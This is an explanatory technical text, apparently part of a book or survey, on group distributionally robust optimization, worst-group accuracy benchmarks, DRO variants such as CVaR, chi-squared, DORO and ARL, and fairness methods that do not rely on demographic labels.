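The algorithm begins with equal group weights $q_g$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with the same chance for every group, and then an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

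Suppose the four weights are 0.25 each, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to $0.25\,e^{0.2}$, about 0.305. Dividing the weights by their sum leaves that group with 0.289 and each of the others with 0.237. A single draw changes the weights only a little, but the effect of a lasting difference in loss compounds. If the group's loss stays 1.5 above that of the other three, it holds 87% of the total weight after 20 draws from each group.

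Drawing equally from the four groups in the first step also gives them equal influence before any weight changes. Each photograph of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each photograph of a landbird on land.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO instead picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. A loss estimated from a few examples is noisy, and when two groups are nearly tied, a small error is enough to send all of the training from one to the other. Under the gradual rule such errors partly cancel over many steps, and both groups keep some weight. For convex losses the gradual rule also comes with the same kind of guarantee as Stochastic-AFL. To bring the expected worst-group loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it needs at most

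$$T = \frac{40\,m^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(D^2 G^2 + M^2 \log m\right)$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of groups and $D$, $G$ and $M$ bound the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Doubling the number of groups therefore takes more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

### When a perfect fit leaves no worst group

Sagawa and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both pretrained on large general datasets. With the usual settings, training to minimize average loss reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group. The average loss and the largest group loss are then both close to zero, so the model is nearly optimal under either objective. The gradients are also close to zero, so the adversary's choice of group weights makes almost no difference.

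Sagawa and colleagues used two kinds of regularization to keep the models from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, set to 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which for the image datasets meant a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data, with training on average loss before the slash and group DRO after it.

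| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The first row supports the argument on CelebA and MultiNLI, but less clearly on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained almost 17 points even though both models fitted the training data perfectly. Many models can fit the data perfectly, and the group weights probably influenced which one training reached.

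Regularization without group DRO greatly reduced the worst group's accuracy on the two image datasets. A network under a strong penalty cannot fit every example, and minimizing average loss leaves the errors where they raise the average least. On Waterbirds, a network trained this way classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO under the same penalty. The two objectives lead to different models only when fitting one group better means fitting another worse, as in the capacity example, and in these networks regularization created that trade-off.

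### Equal weights or adaptive weights

Much of this improvement might come just from giving small groups more weight, so Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples every group equally often throughout training. Upweighting minimizes the average of the group losses, so it is still a utilitarian rule, but it counts each group equally regardless of size. They searched over penalty strengths and stopping times for all three methods.

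| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, average training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Worst group, upweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Worst group, group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Overall average, average training | 97.0% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Overall average, upweighting | 95.1% | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Overall average, group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% | 81.4% |

On the image datasets, weighting the groups equally accounts for most of the gain: 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. The max-min rule adds the rest. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than training on average loss, apparently because it overemphasized the rare groups. Group DRO, which reduces a small group's weight once its loss falls below the others', gained 11 points there. Across the three datasets, group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 points (MultiNLI) and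 3.5 points (Waterbirds).

If the loss is convex, some fixed weights make the max-min model optimal, but finding them amounts to solving the max-min problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which a compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1. This can happen if, for instance, the compromise has a loss of 0.6 on both examples and each of two specialist models has a loss of 0 on one example and 1 on the other. The weighted loss is then always 0.6 for the compromise and at most 0.5 for the better specialist, so no weights make the compromise optimal. Gradient steps may still settle at the compromise, because under mild conditions some weights make it a stationary point, where the weighted gradient is zero.

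The comparison assumes that the developer knows which attribute misleads the model. To test a poorer choice of groups, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for average training under the same penalty.

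### The group adjustment moves the zero point

Even under a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 percentage points worse on new images than in training, while the largest did only 1.0 point worse. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by adding a term that shrinks with the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The developer chooses the constant $C$. The square root follows the form of generalization bounds such as the one for agnostic federated learning.

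Since the added term does not depend on $\theta$, it leaves every group's gradient unchanged and works only through the weights. Like any added constant, it would have no effect in average training, but under the max-min rule it moves the group's zero point. With utility $u_g = -L_g$, the adjusted objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \min_g \left( u_g - \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

This is the equal-gains rule with a disagreement utility of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Smaller groups have higher zero points, so they count as worse off than larger groups at the same training loss.

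| Group | Added at $C = 2$ | Added at $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (56) | 0.267 | 0.535 |
| Landbirds on water (184) | 0.147 | 0.295 |
| Waterbirds on water (1,057) | 0.062 | 0.123 |
| Landbirds on land (3,498) | 0.034 | 0.068 |

If the smallest and largest groups tie for worst at $C = 2$, the smallest group's training loss is 0.23 lower than the largest group's. At $C = 4$, it is 0.47 lower.

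In the Waterbirds experiments with $C = 0$, the model classified waterbirds on land well in training but poorly on images held back for choosing between models (the validation set), which lowered worst-group accuracy. At $C = 2$, validation accuracy was about equal across groups. At $C = 4$, the adjustment was too strong, and accuracy rose on small groups but fell on large ones such as landbirds on land. The best setting raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and new data varied less, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

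One can defend the adjustment without appealing to bargaining, because if $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ were exactly the gap between a group's training loss and its loss on new data, the adjusted rule would be plain max-min on new data, with the same zero point for every group. But the formula uses only the group's size, so two groups of the same size get the same adjustment even if one has clean labels and the other has noisy ones. Training on excess loss, by contrast, sets each group's zero point by how hard its data are. The adjustment can also let one group dominate training. As all the training losses approach zero, the smallest group always has the highest adjusted loss and its weight tends towards one, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from that group's training examples.

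Unlike Mohri and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, which works in the opposite direction, the adjustment raises a small group's weight, because the group's true loss is probably higher than its measured loss. Sagawa and colleagues can do this because the strong penalty on the parameters already limits overfitting.

### Training on losses, choosing by accuracy

Group DRO compares groups by their losses during training, but the developer then chooses the penalty, the stopping time and $C$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This changes the utility scale and can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every image in group A. In group B, it assigns the right answer 0.99 on nine images out of ten and 0.05 on the tenth. Group A has an average loss of 0.51 and perfect accuracy, while group B has an average loss of 0.31 and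 90% accuracy. Training would give more weight to A, while model selection would favor improvements in B. The rule that a common increasing transformation leaves the max-min choice unchanged does not apply, because accuracy is not a function of a group's average loss.

The constant $C$ connects the two scales because it shifts zero points measured in loss, but the developer chooses it for its effect on accuracy. Model selection can therefore correct some of what training gets wrong, if the validation data contain enough examples of every group. Waterbirds is a favorable case because its makers could paste birds onto any background, so they split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test images. They warn that selection would be noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

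### The challenge from simpler methods

In 2021 and 2022, several research teams asked whether the adversary was necessary. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the misleading attribute is a mention of an identity such as religion or gender. One method they compared, subsampling, discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

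| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differed by a statistically significant amount only on MultiNLI. Subsampling matched group DRO on Waterbirds using 224 of the 4,795 images, and on average it took about a seventh of the time per pass through the data. Average training did far better on Waterbirds than the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported, which suggests that part of the earlier difference came from the choice of settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending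 on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

Subsampling also needs much less regularization. With only weak regularization, it lost 1.5 points on average, while group DRO lost 10.3 and equal sampling lost 12. The behavior of linear classifiers may explain this. If the classes can be separated, unregularized gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Removing examples can move that boundary, but changing their weights does not.

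MultiNLI is the exception, according to Idrissi and colleagues, because its spurious correlation is mild. Negation words appear in only 7% of the pairs, so a classifier must learn much from the rest. Subsampling leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, whereas group DRO can reduce the classifier's reliance on negation words without discarding the other evidence. Equal weights were therefore about as good as the max-min rule when one shortcut explained most of the training data, but clearly worse on MultiNLI, where it did not.

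Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, traced poor worst-group accuracy to the network's last layer. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs these features to reach an answer. A network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% on birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

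Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set that has equally many examples from every group. The paper that introduced it reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO; 88.3% compared with 88.9% on CelebA; 74.7% compared with 77.7% on MultiNLI; and 70.1% compared with 69.9% on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer takes minutes and requires group labels only for the held-out data. No group can dominate the retraining, because the groups' weights stay equal throughout.

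Last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data looked as imbalanced as the training data, and for some time it was unclear why. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the improvement depended on the group balance of the held-out set. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when that set was better balanced than the training set, but retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that features behave differently on examples the network has not yet seen. Variants that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly.

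### Training on the group that helps the others

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, raised a different objection, that one group can dominate training. They trained a linear classifier on three groups with 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the labels in the first group. The classifier could not fit the wrong labels, so the first group always had the highest loss and group DRO trained almost entirely on it. This resembles the coin-flip client example, except that the test labels were correct, so the group's high training loss did not mean that the model would perform badly on it at test time.

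Their method, common gradient descent, gives weight to the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of group $i$'s loss. A small step along group $i$'s gradient reduces the sum of all the group losses roughly in proportion to $\sum_j g_i^\top g_j$. This quantity is large when the groups' gradients point in similar directions. To keep the sizes of the gradients from distorting the comparison, the final rule uses the cosine of the angle between them and scales it by the losses:

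$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \exp\!\big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{L_i L_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\big)}{\sum_s \alpha_s \exp\!\big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{L_s L_j}\,\cos(g_s, g_j)\big)}$$

If the groups' gradients are unrelated to one another, only the term $j = i$ remains, and the rule reduces to group DRO's exponential update.

In the test with flipped labels, common gradient descent lowered the worst group's loss from 0.35 to 0.25. In another test, three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples had slightly different correct boundaries. Group DRO divided its weight between the two extreme groups, including the one with two examples. Common gradient descent concentrated on the middle group, and the worst group's loss fell from 0.77 to 0.59. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.1% to 90.0% on CelebA, with no clear difference on MultiNLI.

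Piratla and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the average of the group losses. Its aim is therefore utilitarian between groups, like that of upweighting, and any benefit to the worst-off group comes from features that the groups share. They also ran group DRO on datasets where the groups are hospitals, countries or regions of the world. It did worse than average training in four of five comparisons, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. On CivilComments it did better, reaching 70.0% against 56.0% for average training. On these results, group DRO is most useful when the developer has identified a particular shortcut and the groups are about equally noisy.

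### Comparisons since 2025

Later methods have outperformed group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, the benchmarks it became known for. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) evaluates group DRO, last-layer retraining and several other methods under one setup, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks for its own method. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a handful of examples does not cover the variety within a group, however much weight each one gets, and that every additional misleading attribute divides the data into still smaller groups.

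Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO with last-layer retraining when some groups have very few images. In most of their nine tests, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine tests, often by a wide margin. On synthetic images of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before correction, 4.8% after last-layer retraining and 50.3% after group DRO. Small groups hurt last-layer retraining more because it uses a balanced dataset, which can have no more images per group than the smallest group has.

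The most consistent method in their study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new examples by altering each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label, which adds examples to the small groups. Worst-group accuracy on the squares rose to 88.3%, and the method beat group DRO in six of the nine tests. It needs no group labels, but it does need a reliable teacher, and the experiments used an unbiased model instead of a human expert. The method failed on one set of tissue images from different hospitals, where it scored 36.2% and group DRO scored 75.6%, the best result of all the methods.

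With two validation images per group, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models is partly luck. In a test on smiling faces, group DRO with the true group labels reached 4.8% accuracy on the worst group, below the uncorrected network's 7.3%. With labels from an automatic tool that mislabeled most of one small group, it reached 40.8%. Delzer and Bender take such reversals as a sign that model selection on so few images is unreliable.

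### Tasks and difficulty levels in language-model training

In 2026 researchers applied group DRO to the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason. In the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization, "group" instead means a set of responses to one prompt. The model writes several responses, a program checks each one and assigns a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, none is above average and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

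In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) treated each task as a group. The tasks included Countdown arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and visual pattern problems. They found that the loss is useless for setting the weights, because it can be zero both when every response is wrong and when every response is right, so they computed the weights from the rewards.

Under the strict max-min rule, nearly all the weight went to the worst task and shifted abruptly when another task became the worst, while Countdown got almost none for long periods. The proposed remedy adds each task's recent improvement to a multiple of its reward and raises the weight of tasks for which this total is low. A task that gets little weight stops improving or gets worse, so its weight rises again. But a task that the model cannot learn has both a low reward and no improvement, so it can still dominate the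 weighting.

The weights can also fail to take effect when some tasks have more prompts with uniform rewards than others, because those prompts drop out. If two tasks have equal weights but one loses 80% of its prompts and the other loses 20%, the first supplies only a fifth of the prompts that affect the model. Ramesh and colleagues correct for this by sampling more prompts from the tasks that lose more. Their full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over the standard algorithm and by 6 points over DAPO, a stronger variant, while average accuracy remained competitive.

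In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. The algorithm gives more weight to difficulty levels with a high average loss and corrects for how common each level is. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% higher than with the standard algorithm.

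This version is harder to read as egalitarian. When the model learns to solve a problem, that problem moves to an easier level, so the hardest level stays hard by definition, however much the model has improved on the problems that used to be there. The weights also depend on the kind of loss that Ramesh and colleagues rejected, which may be why the weights come to favor problems at the edge of the model's ability over those it never solves. This is a sensible use of training time and keeps impossible problems from dominating, but it does not prioritize the worst-off group.

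## Fairness without demographics: when nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which developers often lack. The makers of a speech recognizer might not ask users about their background, or might not know which accents will cause trouble. Sometimes the law forbids asking, as with US creditors, who generally may not collect an applicant's race, religion or sex (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*). Labelling only some of the groups does not solve the problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that training for the worst-off labelled group gives no direct control over the loss of an unlabelled group, which may even rise.

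### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, added a second problem. People whom a service treats badly stop using it, so the next version trains on less of their data and may serve them even worse. If group $k$ has $n_k^t$ users in round $t$, its expected size in the next round is

$$n_k^{t+1} = n_k^t\,\nu\big(L_k(\theta^t)\big) + b_k$$

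Here $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and the retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay at a given loss. The developer retrains the model on the current users in every round.

In the simplest example, the model is a single number $\theta$. Group A wants it to be −1 and group B wants it to be 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and what they want, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stay. Minimizing the average loss sets $\theta$ to the average of what all users want, which is closer to the larger group's preference. Each group gains 1,000 new users per round, and A starts with 1,800 users and B with 1,200.

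| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40% | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2,892 | 1,170 | 29% | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| 20 | 6,012 | 1,064 | 15% | 0.09 | 2.89 |

By round 20, 91% of A's users stay for another round, but only 6% of B's do.

Starting with equal groups would not help for long. At $\theta = 0$ both groups have a loss of 1 and keep the same fraction of their users, so in theory they stay equal. But if chance gives A a small lead of $d$ users out of $S$, the model moves to $-d/S$, and the losses become about $1 - 2d/S$ for A and $1 + 2d/S$ for B. After some users leave, A's lead is about $3d/e$, or $1.10d$, so it grows by about 10% per round.

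Not every retention function has this effect. If a fraction $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$ stayed instead, the lead would shrink by about a third per round, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would make up most of both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition. When $K$ groups have equal sizes and the same loss $L$, and the loss is strongly convex, the balance is unstable if

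$$\rho\big(G H^{-1} G^\top\big) > \frac{K\,(1 - \nu(L))}{-\nu'(L)}$$

$G$ contains the gradient of each group's loss, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly a shift in the groups' shares changes their losses. The right side is small when retention is high and sensitive to loss. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4. With absolute instead of squared distance, the model jumps to the larger group's preferred value as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function can make the balance stable.

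The max-min rule sets $\theta = 0$ whatever the group sizes. A's lead then shrinks by 63% per round, and both groups settle at about 1,582 users. That makes 3,164 users in total, compared with 7,076 under average training in round 20, so a company that only counts users would have no reason to switch. The case for max-min here is about what happens to group B. Hashimoto and colleagues make it in Rawls's terms, arguing that the difference principle is stable because the worst-off have reason to consent to it.

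### Protecting every set above a minimum size

Applying max-min directly requires knowing the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, and they protect every set of people of that size.

The simplest objective of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Suppose ten people have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. The average is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 1.7. No group of two or more of these people can have a higher average loss, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every such group.

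Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write CVaR in two equivalent forms. In the first, an adversary distributes weight over the $N$ individual examples but may give none of them more than $1/(\alpha N)$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q_i \le 1/(\alpha N)} \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \Big\}$$

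The subscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example the cap is 0.5, so the adversary splits the weight between the two worst-off people. The second form, the dual, replaces the adversary with a threshold $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.8$ it gives $0.8 + 0.5 \times (0.6 + 1.2)$, which is again 1.7.

Capping the weight of each example also caps the weight of each group. A group with a share $p$ of the data can get at most $p/\alpha$ of the weight. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a group with 1% of the data can get at most 5% of the weight, while a group with 20% can get all of it. Lowering $\alpha$ protects smaller groups, but it also lets fewer examples dominate training. At $\alpha = 1$ the objective is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha = 1/N$ a single example can hold all the weight.

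Hashimoto and colleagues themselves used a chi-squared ball, which contains every distribution $Q$ within a certain chi-squared distance of the data distribution $P$. This is the distance that Mohri and colleagues penalized between mixtures of clients, applied here to individual examples. The objective is the highest average loss in the ball:

$$L_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{Q:\ \chi^2(Q \| P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)^2$$

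Its dual form comes from Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*:

$$L_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\big]} \Big\}$$

Examples with losses below $\eta$ have no influence on the gradient, and those above it have influence proportional to their excess over $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.7$, only the three worst-off of the ten people count, with 5%, 33% and 62% of the weight. A developer can treat $\eta$ as a hyperparameter and train on the average of $(\ell - \eta)_+^2$.

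Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the loss of any group with a share of at least $\alpha$ is no higher than CVaR, which is no higher than the chi-squared objective. The chi-squared bound is looser than necessary. A group with share $\alpha$ is at most $1/\alpha - 1$ away from the whole population, so a radius of 4 would suffice for $\alpha = 0.2$, but the formula gives 16. A ball of that radius covers groups as small as 6% and lets a group with 1% of the data hold up to 41% of the weight. In the example of the ten people, it allows all the weight to fall on the worst-off person, which raises the bound from 1.7 to 2.0.

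Both bounds are tightest when the members of a group have similar losses. They can be very loose for classification errors. If a classifier is wrong about 20% of people, its error rate on the worst 20% is 100%, even if every group has the same 20% error rate.

The bound can also limit the feedback loop. If the worst-case loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share falls below $\alpha$, so the same $\alpha$ remains valid in the next round. This requirement can be strict. If a group supplies 30% of newcomers, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users, then this group must keep at least 85% of its users for the guarantee to hold. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

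### A simulation and a keyboard

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on two simulated groups, each with 1,000 newcomers per round. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classified only half of the other group correctly. When the model was trained to minimize average loss, random fluctuations eventually gave one group an advantage, and in most runs the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. With a threshold chosen for $\alpha = 0.2$, the robust objective kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy was 75% even for a minority that made up 1% of the data, perhaps because the large radius allows such a small group to receive so much weight.

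A second experiment tested text completion on 366,361 tweets in two varieties of English, which the researchers call African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained simple word-prediction models on five mixtures of the two varieties, once by minimizing average loss and once with the robust objective. Each of 1,000 online workers then retyped ten tweets in one variety with one model's help, rated the suggestions from 1 to 5, and answered whether they would use the system again. The researchers fed these answers into the retention model instead of running a live service.

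The robust objective raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the majority. The workers did not have to speak the variety they typed, so the experiment shows how well the models completed the tweets, not how the tweets' writers would have reacted. The minority was also more satisfied than the majority in the end. Comments suggested that people valued a correct guess at slang more than one at a common word, a difference the training loss does not capture.

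A similar loop can arise when a model's decisions determine which outcomes it is later trained on. A lender, for instance, finds out whether applicants repay only when it accepts them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can move the model away from the stable solution. The paper's remedy is to use a worst-case loss for everyone whose outcome is unknown, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of that solution.

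### When the worst-off are errors

A group may have a high loss because the model neglects it, but an example may also have a high loss because it is mislabelled or its outcome is unpredictable. The robust objective treats these cases the same. Like agnostic federated learning with the coin-flip client, it measures everyone's loss from zero, so it gives priority to examples that no model could predict. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem and left it open. They also advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

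Zhai and colleagues showed this effect on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. CVaR and the chi-squared objective both did worse than average training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, 200 at a time, and both methods became accurate and stable. This alone does not prove the removed records were errors, since they may have included people whom the model served badly. In a more direct test, the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Average training became only slightly worse, but both robust methods became much worse.

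The objection holds even when the labels are correct. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that a ball around the data also contains distributions in which the features or labels within each group have changed. These changes can determine the worst case even if they are unrelated to demographic fairness.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is outliers. In each batch, it discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-squared objective to the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the example of ten people, it drops the loss of 2.0, and the worst 20% of the other nine have an average loss of 1.13.

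| Worst-group accuracy | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in every comparison, though some gains were within the margin of error. Without DORO, CVaR and the chi-squared objective lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to about 83%.

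These results still depend on group labels. Zhai and colleagues chose among models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and found no satisfactory way to choose without the labels. The best $\alpha$ was also far from the smallest group's share of the data. In CelebA that share was about 0.8%, but both versions of DORO worked best at $\alpha = 0.25$. Under CVaR, that value limits the smallest group to about 3% of the weight, so in practice $\alpha$ set the balance between average and worst-case training, and the guarantee did not cover the smallest groups.

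*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. DORO also raises a moral problem because it identifies outliers by their losses alone. If a badly served group is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the filter may remove the people the method should protect.

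### Groups that features can describe

Lahoti and colleagues restrict the adversary instead of the data. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model $f$ looks at an example's features and label and returns a number between 0 and 1, which determines the example's weight:

$$w_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j, y_j)}$$

The adversary trains $f$ to raise the weighted loss, and the learner trains the main model to lower it. A simple $f$ can give extra weight to a region of the data, such as people with certain jobs and a positive label, but it cannot pick out wrong labels scattered at random. A more flexible $f$ could find smaller groups but might also learn to find the errors. Lahoti and colleagues used a linear function. The 1 in the formula also limits how much a few examples can dominate the loss, by spreading half of the total weight evenly over all the examples.

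They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They used Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a law-school admissions dataset. They removed race and sex from the data and tuned ARL without group labels. The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group. For the chi-squared method, it shows the better result from two ways of choosing $\eta$.

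| Lowest group AUC | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-squared | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

ARL beat the chi-squared method on all three datasets, but on COMPAS it did slightly worse than training to minimize average loss. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this is because the COMPAS labels are noisy and the groups are harder to recognize from the other data. A linear model could infer race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS, though accuracy can also be high simply because one group is much larger than the others. When they flipped labels in Adult at random, ARL and the chi-squared method with $\alpha = 0.2$ did about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. The chi-squared method's performance then fell sharply, as one would expect once wrong labels alone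 can fill the worst fifth of the data.

ARL therefore protects a group only if a simple function can identify its members from the features and labels. Without demographic data, the developer cannot check whether this holds for a particular group.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) also learns groups from features, but trains a separate classifier for each. Every group must do at least as well with its own classifier as with the pooled one or any other group's. In bargaining terms, the pooled classifier is the disagreement point, so a group does not count as badly treated just because its outcomes are hard to predict.

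### Recovering hidden groups from mistakes

Other methods try to reconstruct the missing group labels. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, first train an ordinary classifier and then treat its mistakes as a sign of a hidden minority. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of examples, and the classifier follows it 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the minority for whom the shortcut fails makes up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes. Wrong class labels weaken this signal. If 5% of them are wrong at random, the minority's share of the mistakes falls to about 42%.

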